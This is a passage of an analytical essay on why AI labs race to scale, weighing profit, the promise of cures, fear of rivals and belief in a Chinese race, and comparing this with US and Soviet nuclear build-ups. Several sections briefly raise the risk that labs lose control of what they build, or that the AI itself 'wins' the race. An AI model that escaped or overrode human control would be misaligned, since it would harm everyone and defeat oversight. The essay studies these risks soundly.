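Many people at the labs would say that money is only a means. Amodei opens his September essay with his hopes for AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, raise economic growth and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he writes that he feels the urgency personally. Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus that well-managed AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

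Curing disease is also a gain, but it affects a lab's choices differently from profit. If Google's model discovers a drug that cures a patient, Anthropic earns nothing, but the patient benefits just as much. So a lab that cared only about cures could stop while its rivals were making good progress. It would have the most reason to continue if they all stopped, because nobody else would then be working on the cures. A lab that scaled only out of fear would keep going while its rivals made progress and stop if they all stopped.

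Hardly anyone holds the mission in such a pure form. Amodei writes that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. If every other developer stopped for good, he would no longer have reason to worry about authoritarian powers, but humanity would still lack the benefits. He also wants AI to arrive safely and thinks Anthropic is more careful than most, so he might not want to leave the cures to a competitor.

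A lab that scales because it wants the cures AI might bring would probably speed up once the safety margin was wide enough. While the models are dangerous, such a lab has a reason to wait, because a catastrophe could do far more harm than a delay. Amodei now argues this way, saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety research. Once the margin is wide enough, this reason for waiting disappears, and every further month of delay leaves people ill whom AI might have helped.

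The labs' mission also helps them sell shares, which makes it hard to judge how much it motivates them. Dina reports that Amodei promised an "age of miracles" while Anthropic was marketing its shares. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would give up for safety, to make it sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected promises of cures to appeal to investors more than a willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

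### When losing money threatens survival

Nearly all of these figures are also compatible with the view that labs scale out of fear. A lab that falls behind may run out of money and fail, much as a state that falls behind may lose a war. Anthropic charged by usage for 83 per cent of its revenue in 2025, so an unpopular model would soon reduce its income. It also warned investors that failing to meet some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others and put its access to computing at risk. OpenAI, which lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025, depended even more on investors' patience. A company in that position may pursue revenue because it fears it would fail without it.

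This is a good argument about a lab that is short of cash, but Anthropic doesn't look short of cash and could survive a bad year or two in second place. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. Its operating loss that quarter was $567 million, less than 0.5% of that sum. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

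Anthropic might not survive many such years with $895 billion of commitments, but it chose to make them, whereas a state doesn't choose to have an enemy's missiles pointed at it. Much of the danger to Anthropic comes from how much it bet on growth, and it could have bet less if it had wanted only to be safe.

Fear of rivals could also explain this commitment, since a smaller one might have left Anthropic without enough computing power to keep up. The company admits that it has underestimated its needs before, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. On this account, rivals forced it to commit early and on a huge scale. But Anthropic also needed more computing power to meet customer demand, which would have forced it to do the same even without rivals.

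Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising. If survival were the main motive for scaling, they should feel less pressure to scale than a lab that depends on investors. They compete at the frontier anyway, which suggests that a company doesn't have to fear bankruptcy to join the race. It may still fear other losses, though. Google, for example, has reason to worry that people will ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine.

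Better evidence would come from choices that require a lab to give something up, such as which contract terms it seeks and how it uses new money. A lab that scales only because its rivals do should be willing to pay extra for the right to cancel or postpone its computing orders if the whole industry slows down. A lab that scales for gain would rather have the lower price, because it plans to use the machines anyway. If fear of bankruptcy drives Anthropic, the $81.3 billion from the share sale should make it more willing to wait. If it spends the money on still larger commitments while its rivals aren't expanding, it is probably scaling for what it stands to gain.

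Anthropic may soon face a direct test of its promise in Appendix A to delay if it has a clear lead. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, in a second amendment to its prospectus, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expects from future models. That seems to bring the promise close to applying.

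## The view that the race rests on a mistaken belief

Fear and greed can each explain why a lab hurries only if hurrying serves the lab's interests. Some writers doubt that it does. They think labs and governments race because they believe they must, and that by saying so they lead others to believe it too.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, was an early defender of this view. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) pointed out that someone who fears a world-ending machine can try to stop people building it, instead of hurrying to build a safer one first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would best serve their own interests. Chess champions may be playing as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a bad mistake. Similarly, the fact that many companies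 are building AI quickly doesn't show that speed best serves their interests.

Her title comes from a second image, in which several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. If they hold soldiers, a city gains nothing by getting its horse in first. This matters to Grace because people use the race to excuse risks to everyone else and to dismiss any attempt at coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

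### When winning is not worth the risk

In an ordinary arms race, one side can win. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI, in which case rushing could be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person starts to run, reasoning that someone else might run anyway and would be clumsier.

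*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of losing control must be before a lab whose rival has stopped should stop too. A lab that goes ahead gains *W* if it keeps control of what it builds and loses *D* if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, going ahead is worthwhile only if *q* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That limit is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

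These numbers depend heavily on what a leader wants. One commenter replied that fast progress could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who hopes for that might accept a large risk of disaster.

A harder problem is that the rival may not stop. In the post's model, the lab then faces the same danger whether or not it races, so it might as well try to win. But the model treats *q*, the chance of losing control, as fixed, and competition could raise it. This possibility gives the strongest argument that nothing forces anyone to race. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the lab, losing to a rival −1 and losing control −9, and that a rival working alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Staying out is then worth −1.8 on average. If joining makes the race even and raises the chance of losing control to 30 per cent, joining is worth −2.7. With these numbers,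 even a purely selfish lab should stay out if its entry would more than double the risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to think that racing raises the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds some.

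Reliable control of AI wouldn't make the winner safe either. A frightened rival might start a war to prevent its victory, or someone might use the AI to seize power at home. Rapid change could also overwhelm institutions, or people could gradually hand power to machines because those who didn't would fall behind. These arguments are plausible, but the answer to the selfish question depends on how much a race adds to these risks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate that for any of them.

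They also doubt that coming first would bring a decisive advantage. A country fifteen steps ahead might dominate its rivals even if a country one step ahead could not. A long lead is hard to keep, partly because a determined state can probably steal a model from any of today's labs. If they are right, winning is worth less and coming second is less disastrous.

### Whether China is racing

The argument for a national race holds only if a rival is racing or soon will be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They see none of the secrecy and tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, isn't talking or acting as if it wanted to get there first. They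 add that Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do.

Chinese planning documents support this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, the most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

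Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Official plans wouldn't mention a secret programme, and low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and says that top Chinese labs name this shortage as a main constraint. China's failure to pool its computing power is stronger evidence, because a country short of chips has more reason to put them in one place.

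In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also thought it a good sign that many frontier models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. But by May 2026, Anthropic thought Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models to themselves. The chip sales are ambiguous as well, because David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, saw selling chips to China as a way of racing. Transformer quotes him as saying that America wins if the world runs on its technology.

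So there was apparently no publicly visible Chinese crash programme by the autumn of 2026. That is reassuring about Beijing, but not about competition among American labs. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this distinction in the full title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, which adds that US companies are. Even if OpenAI is wrong to believe that China is racing, it may be right to believe that Anthropic is.

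### How talk of a race can start one

If China isn't racing, something else must explain why many Americans believe it is. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

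Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, traces how companies used the story. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. In the oldest and most damaging case, in 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

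This record shows who stood to gain from the belief, but people can also profit from a true belief. Some of those who stood to gain probably hold it sincerely, as Transformer accepts. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that the winner takes all.

Chinese leaders can hear such talk as well as American ones, whether or not it is sincere. Werner supposes that they come to believe the labs' claim that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to whoever leads, while the United States tries to keep advanced chips from China. They might then spend heavily to catch up or steal American models. They might even try to halt everyone's progress by moving against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Any of these would convince Americans that they had been right to race.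 *Against Aschenbrenner* calls this kind of writing "performative" because it helps bring about the danger it claims to describe.

The mechanism is plausible, and the Cold War scare over a "missile gap" is a well-known false alarm about a rival's strength, but there is little direct evidence that the mechanism has changed China's course. Werner cites the $47.5 billion chipmaking fund that China announced in May 2024, after Washington had restricted its access to chips. But this was the third such round of investment in a decade, and Anthropic points out that Beijing's drive to build a chip industry began years before the restrictions. A smaller piece of evidence fits the mechanism better. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance.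 A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential argument against this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be as decisive, and perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them. If AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

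Aschenbrenner agrees with Grace that a close race would be very dangerous. He wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. A two-month lead, he writes, would leave "no margin at all for safety". He thinks a treaty is fanciful because a country that secretly broke it could win everything, and each side would expect the other to try.

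His argument also doesn't depend on China already racing, so evidence that it isn't racing yet doesn't refute him. He writes of what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and he expects soaring AI revenues and ever larger data centres to bring this about. But he also wants America to act now as if a full Chinese effort were certain, which could help convince Beijing that AGI matters.

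Amodei's argument is more about the kind of government that would win. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Anthropic adds that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could remove that limit. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a state is run at home and doesn't make it a threat to others. That is logically right, but Anthropic also accuses Beijing of hacking foreign governments and companies and selling surveillance tools to other autocrats, which, if true, wouldn't be purely domestic matters.

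Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that his plan requires China to do nothing while America builds the means to disarm it. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of such a government. Even a government that shared his fears wouldn't have to abandon caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

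Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a few months are enough, a small amount of cheating could win the race, and Aschenbrenner is probably right that a treaty would be unstable. If the lead must be several years, the other side has time to notice the cheating and catch up. Nobody has settled how long a lead is needed, and the history of weapons is a poor guide to machines that might improve themselves.

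The two sides also disagree about whether China would race if the United States held back. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of a race commonly claim it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would make a Chinese race substantially less likely. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, but they argue that nobody is entitled to that certainty.

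### False beliefs and real fear

Fear may still drive the race even if the race rests on a mistaken belief. A security dilemma needs only fear, and the fear can be misplaced, as it was among the European leaders of 1914 who expected attackers to win quickly. A lab that believes its rivals will never slow down will scale just as hard whether or not it is right.

Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival works much like reassurance in the fear account. If American labs fear a Chinese programme that doesn't exist, good intelligence about China should calm them. But if Beijing started a crash programme in response to American talk, the belief would become true and accurate information would no longer help.

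Correcting a mistake about the prize, however, would affect greedy labs too. A lab that expected to lose control of what it built would have no reason to build it, even with the whole market to itself. But if it thought a careless rival would build the same thing anyway, it might still want to build it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end up with a stag hunt, or assurance game. Knowing the danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into this game, in which fear can still drive labs to race.

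The heads of the labs appear to know about the danger, since several of them signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If they are making a mistake, it is more likely that of Grace's runner, who knows the ice is thin but trusts himself to run more carefully than Bob. Better safety research might make that confidence more justified, but it would also weaken the main selfish reason for going slowly, which is the risk of losing control.

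## Whether a secure deterrent stopped states from building more

The Cold War comes close to testing whether states stop building once they no longer have to fear a first strike. In the late 1950s, American strategists had good reason to think that a surprise attack could destroy most of their country's bombers. By 1967 the Secretary of Defense was telling the public that no such attack could succeed in the foreseeable future. The United States stopped adding missiles at about that time, but over the next twenty years it more than doubled the number of warheads it could send to the Soviet Union.

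### Bombers on the ground

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, gave the best-known warning about the bombers in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He disputed the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking America would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, each with a missile, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive the attack. He put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million, even if the Air Force kept them at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters.

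To retaliate, a bomber would have to survive the enemy's attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy a target that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. If bombers had a 70 per cent chance of completing each of these five steps, only about 17 in 100 would succeed. Wohlstetter pointed to congressional hearings from 1956 showing that the average bomber flew for about 4 per cent of the month, though many people took comfort from the belief that a third of the bombers were always in the air.

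Wohlstetter didn't expect new weapons to settle the matter either. Enthusiasts said that Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and Minuteman, a land-based one, would guarantee deterrence. But not long before, people had also thought that ballistic missiles would be invulnerable on the ground. He thought a country had to keep working at its security as the enemy's weapons changed.

The public worried more about numbers. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs soon showed that the gap was in America's favour. At the end of 1961, the Soviet Union had about 10 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 57.

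Kennedy's government went on building anyway. In December 1962, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, advised him to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* recounts that McNamara admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large a force if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Mistaken fear explains some of the excess but not all of it, because McNamara gave his advice more than a year after the missile gap had turned out to be false, when he was guarding against what he didn't know.

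### How much retaliation was enough

*US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) dates the first Polaris submarine patrol to November 1960 and the first Minuteman alert to October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Five years later the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 656 missiles on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons with an average yield above one megaton, and that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry.

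McNamara's standard for a secure deterrent was "assured destruction", meaning the ability to destroy an attacker as a viable society in a second strike. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon office that did the calculations, wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that officials decided it was enough to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 per cent of Soviet industry. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book quotes them as calling this a "judgment" by the Secretary of Defense that the President and Congress accepted.

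The book's damage estimates show why nobody at the Pentagon saw much point in going far beyond it:

| One-megaton warheads delivered, or the equivalent | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would hit the biggest cities. The second 100 would destroy another 13 per cent of industry, and going from 400 to 800 would destroy only 1 per cent more. Deaths would keep rising for longer, but each doubling would add only about nine percentage points.

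Planners measured destructive power in "equivalent megatons" because a large bomb wastes much of its energy on areas that a smaller one would also flatten. The area a weapon destroys grows roughly with its yield to the power of two-thirds. A 100-kilotonne warhead therefore counts as about 0.22 equivalent megatons, and ten of them would flatten more than twice the area that a single one-megaton bomb would.

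Payne (2012) criticises this method for making a very hard question seem to have a precise answer. The curve shows the point beyond which more bombs destroy little more, but it doesn't show how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. Admiral Arleigh Burke thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, and General Maxwell Taylor thought "a few hundred" missiles would deter it, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*. Burke wanted a larger fleet than he needed to carry those warheads, so that enough of it would survive. All these estimates are in the hundreds, but the United States had 31,255 warheads in 1967.

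### What happened to the arsenals

That was also the largest number it ever had, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The table uses the department's figures except for 1959, which comes from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*. The other two columns come from Norris and Cochran, who took the yields from the department's records and estimated the number of Soviet warheads themselves.

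| Year | All US warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 15,468 | 19,055 | 343 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | 497 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 1,466 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 9,695 | 2,327 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 7,368 | 3,565 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 5,619 | 7,488 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 5,415 | 10,212 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 4,743 | 11,540 |

The second column supports the fear account less than it first seems to. The American stockpile peaked just as McNamara was announcing that retaliation was certain, but strategic weapons, the ones meant for the enemy's homeland, were only part of it. In 1959 the United States had 8,462 non-strategic warheads, more than half of its total, for uses such as fighting on a battlefield or shooting down aircraft. It wanted many of them to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, so the danger to its bombers doesn't explain why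 it built those.

The United States also began its build-up before it faced a serious Soviet threat. The American stockpile grew from 369 warheads in 1950 to 3,057 in 1955, while the Soviet Union had only about 120 strategic warheads in 1956. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead in numbers at six to ten years throughout the build-up. Wohlstetter would have replied that a few hundred warheads could be enough for a first strike if the American bombers shared fewer than 40 bases. That risk justified protecting the bombers but was a poor reason to buy thousands more bombs for them.

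After 1967 the United States slowly reduced its launchers but more than doubled the strategic warheads on them. It had about 2,270 strategic missiles and bombers in 1967, its peak for the decade, about 2,100 in the 1970s and 1,900 by 1989. It held its land-based and submarine missiles almost constant for more than ten years, even while the Soviet Union overtook it. This restraint in launchers is what the fear account predicts of a state that feels secure. But the warheads increased from about 5,300 in 1967 to 10,800 in 1977 and 13,200 in 1987.

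Something similar happened later in the Soviet Union. Its launchers levelled off at about 2,500 in the mid-1970s, while its strategic warheads quadrupled between 1974 and 1989. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world total of nuclear weapons peaked in 1986 at about 70,300. Most of those weapons were Soviet.

### Action and reaction

In the 1967 speech, McNamara said that any nuclear buildup by the United States or the Soviet Union, or even a realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction from the other. His main example was missile defence. He said that if the United States put heavy defences around the whole country, the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to cancel them out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at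 a summit lunch that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

Wohlstetter attacked this idea in two 1974 articles, arguing that the superpowers were rivals but not in an arms race. He found that since the early 1960s American officials had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, so exaggerated fear could hardly have driven them. He also showed that the United States was spending less on strategic forces than before and that the forces' total destructive power had fallen. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's arms control director, replied that both sides were like "apes on a treadmill", still piling up weapons for no military reason.

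The two camps were still arguing forty-five years later, in the letters in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, insisted that the American numbers had gone down. Warnke's grandson answered that Wohlstetter had ignored the new missiles with several warheads each. Both have a point, because the total yield of American weapons fell by more than half between 1960 and 1974 while the number of strategic warheads roughly tripled.

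Wohlstetter's argument is stronger against the idea that each side simply copied the other. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, complained that the Soviets built up whether the Americans were building up or slowing down. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that blames the United States much less than McNamara did, also finds cases in which American restraint preceded Soviet building. But the Soviets had started far behind, and a state that is catching up may keep building for years after its rival has stopped, either out of fear or because it wants to be an equal.

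### More warheads on the same missiles

Most of the later growth came from one invention, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Minuteman III, which went on alert in August 1970, carried up to three warheads. By 1975, 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles were Minuteman IIIs. Poseidon, which replaced Polaris on 31 submarines from 1971, could carry ten warheads.

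The Pentagon first justified MIRVs as a way to protect its ability to retaliate. If the Soviets built a good missile defence, a few surviving American missiles might not get through, but several times as many warheads would. A Pentagon planning memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, warned that the Soviets might deploy such a defence together with accurate MIRVs of their own, though it called this unlikely but technically possible within ten years. Jervis's theory allows for this fear of losing a secure deterrent in the future. In 1972, however, a treaty limited both sides to token missile defences. This largely removed the main reason for MIRVs, yet the United States went on installing them.

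One remaining reason to build more was counterforce, the targeting of the enemy's weapons and other military sites. McNamara made this the official aim in his "No Cities" speech (1962). After a public uproar, he soon played it down in favour of assured destruction, but the military never stopped planning for it. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) argued for a much smaller "finite deterrence" force, and reported that opponents rejected it mainly because they wanted nuclear weapons for use against military targets.

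Counterforce targeting makes it much harder to have enough warheads. Suppose a planner wants 400 warheads for cities and industry. That number hardly changes, whatever the rival builds. But if the planner also wants to target each of the rival's 1,500 missile silos with two warheads, the requirement rises to 3,400, and each new silo adds two more. The rival's planners do the same calculation, see thousands of extra warheads, and build more silos or warheads in response.

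MIRVs also reduced the stability that Schelling had expected from large arsenals. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and an incoming warhead has an even chance of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 and has none left. With three per missile, the attacker can send two warheads to every silo by firing 667 missiles. It destroys 750 missiles and still has 333, against the victim's 250. Striking first is now advantageous, at least if one ignores the victim's submarines, which could still destroy the attacker's cities.

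Some of this came from fear rather than a bid for dominance. A government might want to destroy enemy missiles so that fewer would land on its own cities if war came anyway. The United States had also promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, and it feared that nobody would believe it would risk New York to defend Hamburg unless it could limit the damage to itself. A force that can survive a first strike doesn't remove these fears. The Federation of American Scientists treats "damage limitation" as a separate use of nuclear weapons, distinct from deterring an attack.

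### Whether security would last

Some scholars think vulnerability explains much more of the arms race, because neither superpower could count on its deterrent surviving an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a force able to retaliate is hard to build, and that better sensors and more accurate weapons can make it vulnerable again. In their view, it was sensible for states to keep competing. Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s doubted that mutual vulnerability would last, and competed for technical advantages that could change the balance.

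The Soviet Union had more reason to worry. According to Norris and Cochran, it kept only about 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, compared with about 60 per cent for the United States, and had no bombers on alert. It therefore depended heavily on missiles in silos, which American missiles were increasingly able to hit. Even with thousands of warheads, a Soviet general in 1980 could have doubted how many would survive an attack.

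But if any future breakthrough counts as a vulnerability, fear can explain every weapon anyone builds. The kinds of weapons states chose are better evidence. A state that mainly wants its forces to survive should spread them out and hide them, and the Soviet Union did deploy missiles on trucks and trains in the 1980s. It also put up to ten warheads on each of its 308 SS-18 missiles, which sat in silos. An attacker could destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo, so this arrangement made much more sense for a force that might fire first. The United States did the same in 1986, when it began putting ten-warhead MX missiles in old Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability it had long presented as a serious problem.

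### Services, Congress and standing

In his 1967 speech McNamara also described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which a weapon that worked well brought pressure from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence required. The speech was itself an example, because McNamara argued at length that missile defence would feed the arms race and then announced that the United States would build a limited system, supposedly against China. Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk article recommends a study of the domestic and bureaucratic politics to readers puzzled by that decision.

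Politics may also have influenced the number of Minuteman missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam describes a meeting at which White House staff argued that 450 missiles would do as much as the 950 McNamara was asking for. McNamara agreed, but he wanted 950 because he thought it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without a political disaster.

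The armed services could also turn a warning about vulnerability into a request for more weapons. Wohlstetter had written that deterrence didn't mean matching the enemy's forces, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* drew on his work to argue that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, estimates that the United States built about 66,500 nuclear weapons of roughly 100 types. That variety suggests that many offices and laboratories got the weapons they wanted.

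These pressures explain why the United States built more weapons than deterrence required, but they explain the timing less well. The number of missiles stopped growing in 1967, although the Air Force still wanted more. Politicians could evidently refuse new launchers when the case for them was weak. Extra warheads were easier to approve, perhaps because they fitted on existing missiles and the public couldn't see them.

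The National Security Archive's documents show that both superpowers also sought an advantage and that neither wanted to be in an "inferior" position. Jervis had warned that numbers would matter if leaders thought they did. A government that wants to be seen as an equal judges how much it needs by what the other side has, however safe its own submarines are.

### States that stopped at a few hundred

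Britain, France and China had far smaller arsenals for decades. Norris and Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists about 200 warheads for Britain in 2001, 350 for France and 400 for China. Their figure for China falls to 200 in 2006, probably because they revised the estimate. France still has about 290 warheads in its military stockpile and Britain 225. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180, but it abandoned that plan and in 2021 raised the ceiling to 260.

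Britain relies on submarines that each carry about 40 warheads, and a single submarine hidden at sea can be enough to make retaliation likely. When Soviet missile defences threatened to stop Britain's Polaris missiles, Britain improved the missiles instead of buying many more. It seems to have judged that it had enough. But some of Britain's and France's security came from the arsenal of their ally, the United States.

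China is a better test because it had no such protector after it fell out with the Soviet Union around 1960. It faced two hostile superpowers, yet its force was small and it kept most of its warheads in storage. If vulnerability drove states to build, China should have built many more weapons. It seems to have been content with the chance that a few missiles would survive an attack, because it thought no attacker would risk its own cities on destroying them all. China was also poor, but it could afford hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. So it didn't race, and it accepted a risk of being disarmed that Washington would have found intolerable.

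China's restraint has ended. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had about 620 warheads at the beginning of 2026, and the US Department of Defense predicted in 2022 that it would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Vulnerability could easily explain this growth, because a force that was once big enough may no longer be as American sensors, accuracy and missile defences improve. For example, if a surprise attack left one Chinese warhead in ten and American defences could stop 20, no warheads would get through from a force of 200, but 42 would from a force of 620.

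China's buildup has other possible explanations besides fear. China is much richer than it was, it may expect a large arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, and its leaders may think that a great power should have one. Its choice of weapons doesn't settle which explanation is right. Satellites can find the hundreds of silos it has dug since about 2020, but an attacker would have to use a great many warheads on them, including any empty ones. Fear would be the better explanation if China stops at around 1,000 warheads, and prestige or counterforce would be if it keeps building until it matches the 3,700 in the American stockpile.

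### How much of the building vulnerability explains

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how many American warheads fear of a first strike could explain. McNamara thought 400 one-megaton weapons sufficient, and he advised Kennedy to double the number for insurance. If only one in three would survive and reach its target, a pessimistic assumption for a force with so many submarines, the United States would have needed 2,400 warheads. In 1967 it had about 5,300 strategic warheads, so that fear could account for somewhat less than half of them, and for only 8 per cent of the whole stockpile.

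By 1987 the average American warhead had shrunk to about 200 kilotonnes, or roughly a third of an equivalent megaton. At that size, the same allowance comes to about 7,000 warheads, a little over half of the strategic force. Even on generous assumptions, then, about half of the force had some other purpose. Vulnerability explains much better what kinds of weapons the United States bought in the 1960s, such as submarines and silos, and why it then stopped adding launchers.

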